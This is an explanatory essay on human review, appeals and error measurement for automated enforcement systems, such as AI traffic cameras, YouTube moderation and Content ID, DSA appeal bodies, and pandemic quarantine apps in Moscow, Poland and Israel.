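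Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), disregard or override the output, and stop the system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes several law enforcement tools but does not mention traffic cameras, so whether Article 14 covers a particular camera depends on what the camera does and who uses it. The EU has postponed these requirements to December 2027 at the earliest.

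Article 14 does not specify how many mistakes a reviewer must catch. An agency could satisfy much of it with a good manual and an override button while giving its reviewers ten seconds per case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes the related point that oversight is first a problem of organisational design and only then of interface design.

### YouTube without its reviewers

In March 2020 the pandemic forced YouTube to send home many of the roughly 10,000 people who reviewed its videos. Until then, software had flagged potentially harmful videos and reviewers had usually decided what to do with them. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that in a normal quarter reviewers cleared millions of these videos.

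YouTube let its software remove more videos and accepted more mistakes, rather than remove only what the remaining staff had time to check. Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period* provides the figures for the end of 2019, and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) provides those for 2020.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Reinstated | Overturn rate |
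| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October to December 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 | 23,000 | 22% |
| January to March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% |
| April to June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% |

The first row is only a rough guide because Google later corrected its appeal counts and the number of reinstatements for that quarter, according to its *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Between the other two quarters, removals nearly doubled and reinstatements roughly quadrupled.

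The lack of reviewers was only part of the cause, because YouTube also deliberately accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. This lower threshold for removal would have produced more wrongful removals even with every reviewer at work. Users appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and the overturn rate covers only those, so it doesn't measure how many removals were wrong overall.

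Facebook had also sent reviewers home, but it removed less content. Tubefilter reports that Facebook's removals of suicide-related content fell by 79% and its removals for child sexual abuse fell by almost half.

YouTube limited the damage to people who posted videos. It mostly stopped issuing strikes for videos that no person had reviewed, unless the software rated a violation as very likely. A strike is a formal mark against a channel, and repeated strikes can close the channel. The number of channels YouTube removed stayed at about 2 million per quarter. Other automated enforcers could also reserve their heavier penalties for cases that a person has checked.

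By September YouTube was bringing human reviewers back. Low (2020), in *Why YouTube Had To Replace AI With Humans For Pandemic Content Moderation*, reproduces a Financial Times interview with YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan. He said the software was good at finding potentially harmful videos but often not so good at deciding which to remove, and that people made more nuanced decisions about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. He also defended the software's speed, saying that over half of the removed videos had come down before anyone watched them.

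Losing the reviewers would probably do less harm with today's models than with earlier ones. A platform could still act quickly by having software hide a video at once and a person make the final decision on whether to remove it.

### Wrongful penalties that passed review

Some of New York's mistaken bus-lane tickets went to vehicles in legal parking spaces. heise online's *Public transport AI in New York incorrectly shows hundreds of parking violations* describes a driver who received ten tickets because several buses reported the same parked car. Another driver told NBC New York that the photograph clearly showed his car outside the bus lane. Reviewers could have caught that sort of mistake, and the city declined to say why they hadn't.

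Most of the other tickets came from an error that didn't show in the photographs. OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (2025) reports that the system issued about 3,000 tickets during what should have been a 60-day warning period. Those drivers may well have been blocking the bus lane, so a reviewer could have stopped the tickets only by checking the date against the start of enforcement on that route. The supplier, Hayden AI, said the problem was "really a configuration issue" and had nothing to do with the AI. The company may be right, but the drivers still got tickets instead of warnings.

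In Athens, by contrast, reviewers seem to have caught most of the errors. Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* gives leaked figures for April and May 2026. The cameras flagged about 13,000 cases, of which officers had reviewed 5,500 and approved only 400. They rejected 3,800 because Greek law did not yet allow fines based on average speed. The other 1,300 rejections were mainly phone and seatbelt cases. The software had mistaken dark objects for phones, missed belts against dark shirts, and detected unbelted passengers in empty seats.

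Carscoops also reports that some empty seats triggered notices, but gives no number. The official figures, which are hard to reconcile with the leaked ones, show 2,453 confirmed fines from late March to late May. The authorities accepted 52 of 420 objections, mostly for medical emergencies. Even on the leaked figures, the review worked only because officers were willing to reject three-quarters of the cases that had a legal basis, and it left 7,500 cases waiting.

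In Western Australia, software examines photographs taken from above the car. The WA Government promises in *Safety cameras* that "at least two independent human adjudicators" review each flagged image before a fine goes out. The state began issuing these fines in October 2025. Six months later, road safety minister Reece Whitby confirmed that it had withdrawn some. Bunch, in *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal*, reports that drivers appealed 3,381 of more than 53,000 seatbelt fines and that the transport department withdrew about 2,050.

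Not all of these were errors. In *State waives over $1 million in fines from AI-assisted road safety cameras*, Smy quotes Whitby as saying that the state had waived some fines for people caught several times in quick succession, before they knew about the cameras. In other cases the photograph was accurate but misleading. According to WhichCar, drivers said they were fined because a child had briefly put the seatbelt under an arm, or because a passenger's belt had slipped as they reached for something.

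A second adjudicator can catch the first one's mistakes but can't supply evidence missing from the photograph. If two adjudicators each miss 20% of wrongful cases, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. But neither can tell from a photograph that a child put their seat belt back on a second later, so a few seconds of video would help more in that case than a second adjudicator.

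Whitby argued that the system was working because the state had withdrawn less than 4% of the fines. But about 94% of the fines were never appealed, and nobody knows how many of those were wrong. The 60% success rate among appeals is also a poor estimate of the error rate, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Freeman (2026), the opposition's road safety spokeswoman, writes in *AI Camera Fines Dropped* that police prosecutors abandoned hundreds of contested camera cases because there was "no reasonable prospect" of conviction. She says the government would not tell her how many cases it had dropped or why.

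### How to measure reviewers

An agency can use four methods to measure, without waiting for appeals, how often its reviewers approve wrongful penalties.

1. **Planted cases.** Take old cases that the software flagged and that a panel, with the full footage, agreed were innocent. Mix them unmarked into the reviewers' normal work, and block any penalty that results. Add some confirmed breaches, so that a reviewer can't score well by rejecting everything.
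2. **Blind second review.** Give a random sample of approved cases to an experienced reviewer who doesn't know the first decision. Include some rejected cases, or the second reviewer will know that a colleague approved them all.
3. **Rejection rates.** Assign cases to reviewers at random, then compare how many each one rejects.
4. **Time per case.** Record how long each reviewer has the evidence open.

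Suppose the software flags 10,000 drivers in a month and four reviewers check 2,500 each. The agency also plants 200 innocent cases and 200 breaches, split equally among the reviewers. The reviewers approve penalties in 50 of the planted innocent cases (25%) and reject them in 10 of the planted breaches (5%). They reject penalties in 1,900 of the 10,000 ordinary cases (19%).

Let k be the share of flagged drivers who are innocent. If the reviewers treat ordinary cases as they treat planted ones, they reject 75% of innocent drivers and 5% of guilty ones, so

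0.75k + 0.05(1 − k) = 0.19

which gives k = 0.20. The software therefore flagged about 2,000 innocent drivers, and the reviewers let a quarter of them, 500, go on to receive a fine. That is 6.2% of the 8,100 fines issued. With only 200 planted innocent cases, the 25% could really be anywhere from about 19% to 31%, which means between 350 and 680 wrongful fines. More planted cases would narrow the range.

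The results for each reviewer show where the wrongful fines come from.

| Reviewer | Planted innocent cases approved | Ordinary cases rejected | Median time per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 of 50 | 22% | 70 seconds |
| B | 7 of 50 | 21% | 65 seconds |
| C | 9 of 50 | 20% | 25 seconds |
| D | 28 of 50 | 13% | 8 seconds |

Reviewer D approves more than half of the cases in which the driver is innocent and accounts for about 280 of the 500 wrongful fines. The rejection rates alone would have made D look only slightly too willing to accept the software's flags, because most flagged drivers are guilty and every reviewer approves most cases. Speed alone doesn't show poor review, since C works much faster than A and is almost as accurate. But if each clip lasts ten seconds, D usually can't be watching to the end.

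Blind second review tests whether the planted cases were realistic. If they were, the second reviewer should find about 25 wrongful fines in a sample of 400 approved cases. A much lower number may mean that the planted cases were harder than ordinary ones, or that the second reviewer is missing the same things as the first. A much higher number may mean that the reviewers learned to recognise planted cases. The second reviewer should also check the place and date against the city's own records, because a New York reviewer who looked only at the video would have approved the tickets from the warning period again.

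Before blaming D, the agency should find out whether D has a quota that allows only eight seconds per case. If so, a replacement would do no better, and the managers who set the quota are responsible for the result. The agency should also recheck the roughly 2,180 fines D approved that month. About one in eight is probably wrong, and most of the drivers affected will not know they have grounds to complain.

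## Notice, appeal and redress

Once a wrongful penalty has passed review, the person who receives it is often the only one with a reason to look for the mistake. Dave and Paula Knight avoided a bus-lane fine because they could see that the photograph showed a pedestrian instead of their car, and because they reached someone at the council by phone.

In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, Pasquale (2019) imagines a red-light camera fine that nobody can appeal and that comes straight out of the motorist's bank account. Although no official's bias could affect such a fine, Pasquale argues that a particular person must still answer for each judgment and explain it in ordinary language.

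### What a usable appeal needs

| An appeal needs | Without it |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt notice | People forget what happened, lose their evidence, or repeat the breach without knowing |
| The rule and the evidence | They can't tell whether the system made a mistake |
| A plain reason | They have to guess which point to answer |
| Enough time | Anyone who is ill, abroad or waiting for a document loses by default |
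| Low cost | Paying is cheaper than appealing, even for the innocent |
| A decider who did not make the first decision | The first decider defends the first decision |
| A pause in the penalty | The appellant serves the punishment before winning |
| Repair of knock-on harm | The money comes back but the licence or the job does not |

Appealing can cost more than the filing fee. Suppose a fine is $100, or $50 for anyone who pays within two weeks, and appealing forfeits the discount. An innocent driver who thinks the appeal has less than a 50% chance of success can expect to pay more on average by appealing than by paying early, and the appeal also takes hours. The agency can remove this pressure by keeping the discount available until it has decided the appeal.

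Pausing a penalty during an appeal matters most when the penalty does its damage quickly. YouTube holds the advertising revenue from a disputed video and pays it to whoever wins, which protects both sides. The harm from a suspended driving licence is harder to reverse. Queensland promised to reverse the penalty points it had wrongly doubled, but it had already suspended some drivers' licences, and cancelling the points does not restore lost wages. Repairing an error therefore means tracing all the penalty's consequences, including late fees, bans and records passed to other agencies, and finding everyone else the error affected, whether or not they appealed.

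An appeal can have all these features on paper and still be useless if whoever decides it treats the machine's record as conclusive, as happened to people in Moscow who challenged fines from the quarantine app. Putting the burden of proof on the person appealing can have the same effect, as when Australia's Robodebt scheme left welfare recipients to disprove debts that software had estimated.

### What appeal figures can reveal

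Agencies often cite a low number of appeals as evidence that their systems are accurate. Let a be the share of penalties that people appeal, u the overturn rate, and e_n the error rate among the penalties that nobody appeals. If the appeals are decided correctly, then

total error = a × u + (1 − a) × e_n

An agency usually publishes how often people appeal and how often they win. It rarely knows how many of the unappealed decisions were wrong, though these are nearly all of its cases. For example, if people appeal 1% of fines and win 60% of those appeals, 0.6% of all fines are overturned, but the appeals don't show how many of the other 99% were wrong.

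| Error rate among fines nobody appealed | Total error rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 5.6% |
| 60% | 60% |

The same published figures could come from a system that is wrong in one case in 167 or from one that is wrong in three cases in five. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so e_n is probably below 60%. It is unlikely to be zero, since some innocent people pay to save time or because they never understood the notice. It could exceed u if the system's mistakes fall mainly on the people least able to appeal.

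A random audit can narrow the range. The agency randomly selects 400 fines that nobody appealed, and a panel examines each one with all the available evidence. If the panel finds 20 wrongful fines, e_n is about 5%, and allowing for chance it is probably between 3.3% and 7.6%. The total error rate is then between about 4% and 8%, rather than anywhere from 0.6% to 60%. The precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of fines, so a national agency doesn't need a larger audit than a city.

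The formula also counts every successful appeal as an error and every failed one as a correct decision. Western Australia withdrew some seatbelt fines out of leniency, which raised its overturn rate without revealing any camera errors. An agency should therefore record why each appeal succeeded.

For those reasons, appeals are much more useful for locating errors than for counting them. Ten successful appeals about the same kerb are good evidence of a mapping fault, even if thousands of people fined there never appealed.

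### Copyright claims on YouTube

YouTube's Content ID system compares uploaded videos with reference files supplied by record labels, film studios and other rightsholders. When it finds a match, the rightsholder can use a claim to block the video, take its advertising revenue or just track its views. TorrentFreak reports that YouTube processed 2.5 billion Content ID claims in 2025.

| 2025 | Number | Share |
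| --- | --- | --- |
| Content ID claims | 2,502,941,368 | |
| Disputed by the uploader | 12,840,608 | 0.51% of claims |
| Resolved for the uploader | about 8.7 million | 67.42% of disputes |

With these values for a and u, the known reversals amount to 0.35% of all claims. The total error rate would be 0.35% if all the undisputed claims were correct, and 67%, or about 1.7 billion claims, if they were wrong as often as the disputed ones. The true rate is presumably much nearer 0.35%, but the published figures don't show how near.

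The overturn rate is also odd because the claimant judges the dispute. According to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, the claimant has 30 days to release the claim, reinstate it or ask YouTube to remove the video. If the claimant does nothing, the claim expires. An uploader whose dispute fails may be able to appeal, and the claimant has seven days to judge the appeal. To keep the video down after that, the claimant has to file a formal removal request, and then a lawsuit if the uploader formally contests the request. YouTube explains that it can't determine who owns a piece of music or whether an exception such as fair use applies.

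The 67% of disputes resolved in uploaders' favour includes cases where the claimant missed a deadline. Google's *Transparency Report*, covering the second half of 2023, attributes the results in uploaders' favour to claimants who released the claim or did not answer in time. The remaining third is no more reliable as a measure of correct claims, because YouTube counts a dispute as resolved in the claimant's favour when the claimant upholds its own claim, as *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains.

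Uploaders were more likely to succeed at later stages of the dispute process. Those who appealed against a rejected dispute won 75% of the time in 2025. In 10,698 cases the uploader persisted until the rightsholder had to sue or let the video return, and fewer than 1% of these led to a lawsuit. This suggests that claimants rejected many disputes readily because they risked nothing by doing so. It doesn't prove that the claims they didn't sue over were invalid, since a good claim may not be worth a lawyer's fee.

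Accuracy is only one of several reasons that few Content ID claims are disputed. Over 90% of claims only divert advertising money, and an uploader who earns nothing from a video has little reason to dispute one. When rightsholders used YouTube's public web form to remove videos, uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims. Some of that gap exists because web-form claims are less accurate. YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of them to be likely false assertions of ownership. Much of the rest is probably because uploaders lose more when a video is removed.

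Disputing a claim is also risky because the claimant can respond with a removal request, and if the request is valid, the channel receives a copyright strike. YouTube warns of penalties for repeated or malicious disputes and suggests legal advice for people who are unsure. In *We learn through mistakes*, Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023) interviewed social media creators and found that fear of copyright penalties and an inability to use the appeal processes shaped what they made. Most censored themselves, avoided certain material or adjusted their work before posting it, and appeal figures don't include videos that were never posted.

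Reported error rates leave out errors that nobody detects, as a case involving the distributor Vydia illustrates. In March 2026, a Vydia user claimed several videos by Murphy Campbell, a North Carolina folk singer who performs public-domain songs. According to Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026), Vydia released the claims and banned the user. Its founder, Roy LaManna, said that only 0.02% of the company's more than 6 million claims had been found invalid, which he called amazing by industry standards. That figure, about 1,200 claims, would be the true error rate only if somebody had found every invalid claim.

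Samantha Shokin, another musician, lost both appeals available to her. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) describes how a company that sells an automated takedown tool claimed her recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. YouTube removed the video and put a strike on her channel. When a reporter from the news site 404 Media emailed the company, it dropped the claim within minutes. The company said the video had no views, although it had 125,000. Someone reading YouTube's appeal statistics would see two rejections like hers as evidence that the claim was sound.

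Outsiders can test such a system without relying on appeals. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand private videos to see how Content ID treated different kinds of copyrighted work. They describe the technology as advanced and look for weaknesses in the institutional arrangements around it. A test like this measures how the system responds to chosen uploads, so to estimate e_n, YouTube would also need to audit a random sample of undisputed claims.

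### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act turns much of the list of elements into law for online platforms. Under the final text from the Council of the European Union (2022), a platform that removes or demotes a post, stops payments or suspends an account must give the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" by the time the restriction starts. The statement must cover the facts, the rule, any use of automation in the decision, and how to challenge it.

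The Act also requires all but the smallest companies to report at least once a year how many complaints they received, how long they typically took to decide them and how many decisions they reversed. They must also publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Publishing only an overturn rate would not meet the requirement, which is sensible because readers can learn little from that rate.

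Users have at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Article 20, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires the platform to reverse a mistaken decision without undue delay. The platform may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. So the Act lets software remove a post on its own, but it doesn't let software reject the appeal without human supervision. It doesn't expressly require a different person from the one who made the first decision to review the complaint, and staff who "supervise" thousands of complaints a day could end up approving whatever the software suggests.

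A user who still disagrees can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest and charges users nothing. It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
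| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed the content and overturned the platform's decision | 1,714 | 17% |
| Reviewed the content and upheld the platform's decision | 1,193 | 12% |
| Received no content and decided for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could review. Including the default decisions would raise the figure to 88%, but those show only that the platform didn't send the evidence. The 59% also combines complaints about posts left up with complaints about posts removed. About half of the reviewed cases concerned alleged hate speech that a platform had left up, and campaigning organisations submitted many of these. When people disputed the removal of their own posts, the centre overturned the platform's decision in 52% of nearly 600 reviewed cases. None of these percentages is an error rate for the platforms, because people chose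 which decisions to dispute and the platforms affected which cases the centre could review.

The second kind of selection is worst for account suspensions. The centre began accepting these disputes in June 2025, and they soon became the most common type it received. By March 2026 over 5,000 were eligible, but the centre could review fewer than 150. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, or sent only the user's profile description. The centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it reviewed, but platforms decide which evidence to send, so they can influence that figure, intentionally or not.

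A user who wins by default often gains very little, because the decisions don't bind the platform. Platforms must engage with the process in good faith, but Appeals Centre Europe doesn't consistently learn whether they act on its decisions. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society organisations and knows of only a handful that were carried out. The average decision took 65 days. After Facebook wrongly removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude, the photographer complained in December 2025 and got the picture back in March.

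Content ID has a better rule for silence, under which a claim expires if the claimant doesn't answer within 30 days. A public authority could likewise cancel any fine for which it fails to produce the evidence by a deadline. That would give the authority, which holds the evidence, a reason to find it. Serious cases might need an exception, since few people would want a platform to restore a dangerous account because it lost a file.

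### The Oversight Board and Meta's account bans

Meta funds an outside reviewer, the Oversight Board, through a trust. The Board chooses a small number of the many cases users submit. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but can decline its wider recommendations.

One of the Oversight Board's first cases began in October 2020, when an automated system removed a Brazilian woman's Instagram post about the symptoms of breast cancer. The post showed nipples, which Instagram's rules allowed in posts that raised awareness of the disease. Meta restored the post after the Board selected the case, then argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board ruled anyway, in January 2021, and criticised the lack of proper human oversight. It recommended that Meta tell users when automation had removed their posts, let them appeal to a person in some cases, and continuously audit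 a representative sample of automated removals. Such an audit would provide the kind of measurement that the error formula requires.

A later case shows how little a successful appeal may change. Meta keeps banks of banned images and automatically removes copies of them. One bank wrongly included a cartoon of Colombian police officers beating a man. By the time of the Board's decision in 2022, 215 users had appealed against removals of the cartoon and 98% had won. But the image stayed in the bank, so the system kept removing other people's copies until the case reached the Board. Meta was treating each wrongful removal as a separate mistake. The Board recommended that Meta reconsider any banked image that produced many successful appeals.

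From mid-2025, many Facebook and Instagram users reported that Meta had suspended their accounts for no good reason. The BBC interviewed people whom Instagram had banned for supposedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Some had lost businesses or years of photographs. Several got their accounts back only after journalists contacted Meta's press office. Tens of thousands of people signed a petition that blamed automated moderation and an appeal process that didn't work. Meta acknowledged a technical error affecting Facebook groups but denied a wider problem with accounts.

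These reports show that some bans were wrong and that the ordinary appeal had failed to correct them. They can't show how many, because some complaints come from people whose bans were justified, and wrongly banned people often give up. Appealing outside the platform was little help, since Appeals Centre Europe received almost none of the evidence it needed from Meta. It also doesn't take disputes about child sexual abuse material, so people facing the most serious accusation may have been able to appeal only to the platform that had made it.

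A ban on a whole account also makes appealing harder, since the user may lose the messages, photographs and contacts that could show the ban was a mistake. A platform could instead freeze the account and hide it from others, but let its owner download the contents and read the case against them. It would have to withhold any material that is illegal to possess.

### Letting AI decide appeals

YouTube uploaders filed 12.8 million disputes in a year. At five minutes each, human review would take more than a million hours, while software could decide most of them in seconds each. Software could also request missing documents, accept appeals in any language, and give a person with no legal training the same hearing as one with a lawyer. If appeals became quick and easy enough, more people would file them and fewer errors would go unnoticed.

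An automated appeal system may repeat the mistakes of the system it reviews. Suppose drivers appeal against 2,000 fines, half of which are wrongful. A reviewer who judges independently and gets 90% of cases right will cancel 900 of the wrongful fines and 100 of the correct ones, for an overturn rate of 50%. If the appeals instead go to a copy of the original software that repeats 95% of its mistakes and upholds all its correct decisions, it will cancel only 50 of the wrongful fines. The overturn rate will then be 2.5%, which an agency could easily present as proof that its fines are accurate.

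Using another company's system to decide appeals may not be enough to avoid repeating the first system's errors. The eight models that Chance and Chang tested came from different developers, yet all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. If one of these models wrongly removed a user's post, the user could well lose an appeal decided by another.

Whether the same software can correct an error on appeal depends on the type of error. If a camera fined a driver because a child had briefly slipped out of a seatbelt, the software might reach the right answer once it had the driver's account and some video. If the software mistook a wallet for a phone, showing it the same picture again won't correct the mistake.

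One reasonable compromise is to let software cancel a penalty but not confirm one. It would immediately grant the clearly valid appeals, such as those with a police report for a stolen car, and pass the others to a person who hasn't seen the software's assessment. Some guilty people would learn which excuses the software accepts and escape penalties, so the agency would need to check a random sample of the cancellations. But when a wrongful penalty does ten times as much harm as a missed breach, clearing the innocent quickly justifies a few undeserved cancellations. This arrangement also fits the Digital Services Act better than an appeal in which software issues the rejections and a supervisor reviews the totals.

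### The right to an explanation

The EU's GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in any solely automated decision about them that Article 22 restricts. Lawyers argued for years over whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the particular decision.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

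Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a decision relies on certain high-risk AI systems and seriously affects someone, even if the decision isn't fully automated. That person can ask whoever used the system for a clear explanation of its role and the main elements of the decision. It is unclear how useful Article 86 will be before the Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems apply.

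For a speed camera, a good explanation briefly states the recorded speed, the limit, the tolerance, and the legal order that set the limit, all of which a driver can check. It is harder to explain why a language model judged a post hateful. The model can write a fluent reason, but Chance and Chang's results suggest that it may not be the one that produced the decision. Pasquale would require a person to take responsibility for the reason. That person can test it in the way the court's ruling suggests, by removing the phrase that supposedly broke the rule and running the post again. If the verdict doesn't change, the explanation given to the user was wrong or, at best, incomplete.

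## How pandemic enforcement turned gaps into coercion

In 2020 governments told people who had, or might have, the coronavirus to stay at home, and then had to check whether they did. Moscow and Poland used phone apps that asked quarantined people for selfies. Israel used phone-location data to decide whom to quarantine. All three systems made frequent mistakes. A mistake led to a fine in Moscow, up to two weeks' confinement in Israel, and usually a police visit in Poland.

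### Moscow's Social Monitoring app

Moscow released its app, Social Monitoring, at the end of March 2020, promptly withdrew it for repairs and brought it back in April. Human Rights Watch, which urged the city to scrap it, reports that a mayoral decree of 21 April put anyone with symptoms of a respiratory disease, children included, under the same two-week quarantine as people who had tested positive. The decree also covered everybody who lived with them. Enforcement worked like this:

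1. A doctor asked the patient to sign a quarantine form. A line in small print required the app, and anyone who refused to sign risked forced hospitalisation.
2. The patient had 24 hours to install the app, according to Meduza's *Self-quarantined Moscow professor says she was fined for failing to install* (2020).
3. The app tracked the phone's location and asked for selfies at random times, to show that the patient had not gone out and left the phone behind.
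4. If the phone seemed to be elsewhere, or no selfie arrived, the patient automatically got a fine of 4,000 roubles (about $56). Failing to install the app also brought a fine.
5. The patient could contest the fine with the city or in court.

The patients' duty was to stay at home, but the app mostly tested whether they answered their phones. The form did not explain how to use the app or what would trigger a fine. In *As Russia Lifts Lockdowns, Expanded Surveillance Network May Remain*, Luxmoore describes Marina Khublarova, a mother of seven who received a request every two hours, day and night. The requests continued after she went into hospital, where she switched on the lights of a shared ward to photograph herself.

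The table combines her case with others from Human Rights Watch, Euronews and an Associated Press report that NDTV carried.

| The patient's account | Fines |
| --- | --- |
| An ambulance took Marina Khublarova to hospital | Two, for leaving home and sending no photo that day |
| The app crashed when Maria Alexeyeva, a nurse, tried to take a selfie | Eleven, worth more than her monthly wage |
| Vladimir Perevalov installed the app but never received a request | Three |
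| Irina Karabulatova, bedridden for a year, tried to install the app and failed | Two, for not installing it |
| Svetlana Bystrova stayed at home and didn't know she needed the app | Four, two of them because the app had "detected" her outside |
| Alexander Murashev could not read the small print because he was ill | At least one, for a period before the app's release |

Other patients slept through a request and had been fined by the time they woke. Most of these accounts rest on the patient's word, but in some, nothing the patient did could explain the penalty. Bystrova, for example, had never installed the app, so it could not have detected her anywhere.

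The app kept running until ten days after the patient obtained a certificate of recovery. To get the certificate, the patient had to visit a clinic with the app still on, and the app could record the visit as a breach of quarantine.

In just over a month the city issued about 54,000 fines, worth $3 million, among nearly 70,000 registered users. By the end of May it had received more than 2,500 complaints and faced more than 200 lawsuits. The head of the city's technology department had insisted that "no fines were issued by mistake", but the city said it was cancelling 468 fines for missed selfies, fewer than 1% of the total, because the requests had gone out in the middle of the night.

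The number of fines doesn't show how many were wrong, since many people do break quarantine. *Troubling study finds Israelis lie about contracting corona, put lives at risk* (Limor, 2020) reports army data showing that about 140,000 of the 340,000 Israelis who were supposed to be isolating did so only partly or not at all. Many of the Muscovites who were fined had probably gone out too. Human Rights Watch estimates the wrongful fines at "hundreds, if not thousands". The city's records could not narrow that range much, because a missing selfie could mean that a patient had gone shopping without a phone or was asleep.

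This is also why appeals were hard to win. Leonid Solovyov, whose legal aid group was working with over 100 people who had been fined, said these people had to prove they had done nothing wrong, while the authorities relied on the app's data. Someone who was asleep alone at three in the morning can't prove it, though Khublarova at least had an ambulance record. Solovyov said the city did overturn some fines, but only in the "most egregious cases". Karabulatova's fines were dropped, with an apology, after her story made national headlines, and she credited the journalists. Officials later promised to lift Alexeyeva's fines as well. Then her mother, who did not have the app, was fined because the app had supposedly detected her leaving the flat.

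### Poland sent a patrol

Poland's Home Quarantine app, launched in March 2020, asked users for a selfie at unpredictable times and checked the face and the phone's location. If no valid selfie arrived within 20 minutes, the system alerted the police, who were supposed to go and see whether the person was at home, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Inside Poland's stay-at-home "selfie" app*.

The Polish government presented its quarantine app as a substitute for police visits. bne IntelliNews' *Poland launches app to track people in coronavirus quarantine* quotes the minister in charge, Marek Zagorski, as saying that "the idea is exactly the same as for unannounced visits". In a report that Futurism summarised, a spokesman said people could choose between the app and the visits at launch. The app soon became compulsory, and the police told users in a leaflet that it would spare them daily visits,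 though officers might still visit at random.

Breaking quarantine in Poland could bring a fine of up to 30,000 zlotys (€6,540), compared with about €50 in Moscow. But a missed selfie was only a reason to check whether someone had broken quarantine. AlgorithmWatch's account is highly critical of the app but mentions no automatic fines.

Technical faults kept requests from reaching two users. Perevalov in Moscow, who said he never received one, got three fines. Pawel Fuchs in Poland complained in a review that his requests had stopped after a couple of days and that the police were "bothering" him for not doing his tasks. Fuchs could open the door and show that he was at home.

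The Polish app worked poorly. People fooled it by faking their phone's location, and mocked it by photographing themselves outdoors with cardboard cut-outs of their rooms. Sławomir Gadek answered every request for a week, but two officers still came every day and asked him to wave from his balcony. A reporter quarantined in April 2021 got no requests or visits. Police recorded more than 82.5 million visits to people in quarantine over about 20 months, well over 100,000 a day, so the app can't have replaced many visits.

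Visits on that scale take a lot of officers, but Moscow would have needed far fewer checks. Its 54,000 fines averaged roughly 1,500 a day. About 18 people working seven-hour shifts could have made a five-minute call to the patient before each fine. Some patients would have lied about where they were, and the city may have had more alerts than fines. Still, a city of 12 million could have afforded the staff for several times as many calls.

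### Israel's quarantine orders by text message

Israel's system could confine people who did not know they might have met a patient. Its domestic security agency, the Shin Bet, already had a secret counter-terrorism database known as "the Tool". Brookings' *How Israel's COVID-19 mass surveillance operation works* describes how the government used it to trace patients' contacts from March 2020. The Health Ministry gave the Shin Bet the name, identity number and phone number of each new patient. The Shin Bet searched two weeks of location data from the phone companies for anyone who had spent at least 15 minutes within two metres of the patient. The ministry then texted those people an order to quarantine. Anyone who disobeyed risked a large fine or jail.

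Phone-location data can't reliably measure a distance of two metres, especially indoors. Privacy International's *Israel* notes that during a food delivery, for example, the system could not distinguish two people in the same room from two people on either side of a door. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) reports that the Tool flagged people on different floors, or in different flats, of the same building as close contacts. Israel Hayom's *Israelis sue government for forcing them into quarantine* (2020) reports that one person who sued over a wrongful quarantine order lived in London.

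The text message didn't help people spot such mistakes, because it did not tell them where the contact had happened or exactly when (Toch, 2020, *Eroding Trust*). When the government restarted the tracking in July 2020, after a three-week pause, people at first had no way to appeal. The ministry opened a hotline a few days later, but calls overwhelmed it. People had to stay in isolation until they had an answer, so an appeal that took a week used up half of the two-week order.

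The Jerusalem Post's *12,000 Israelis mistakenly quarantined by Shin Bet's tracking system* gives the ministry's figures for the first week of July. The ministry sent 70,949 messages, about a third of the recipients appealed, and 54% of those appeals succeeded, which freed about 12,000 people. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Epidemiological Studies to Break the Chain of Transmission* covers July and most of August and includes objections to every kind of quarantine order. The ministry accepted about 62% of them, rejected 13%, and closed the rest for various reasons.

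An unusually large share of people appealed, so these figures are more informative than most appeal statistics. If the appeals were decided correctly, at least 17% of the first week's messages were wrong, even if everyone who didn't appeal had been in contact with a patient. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz (2020), in *Evaluating the Efficiency of Contact Tracing Technologies*, use accepted appeals the same way and get 17% to 24%, depending on the week. The Supreme Court later used a figure of about 40%. Some callers may have talked their way out of a justified quarantine, which would make all these estimates too high.

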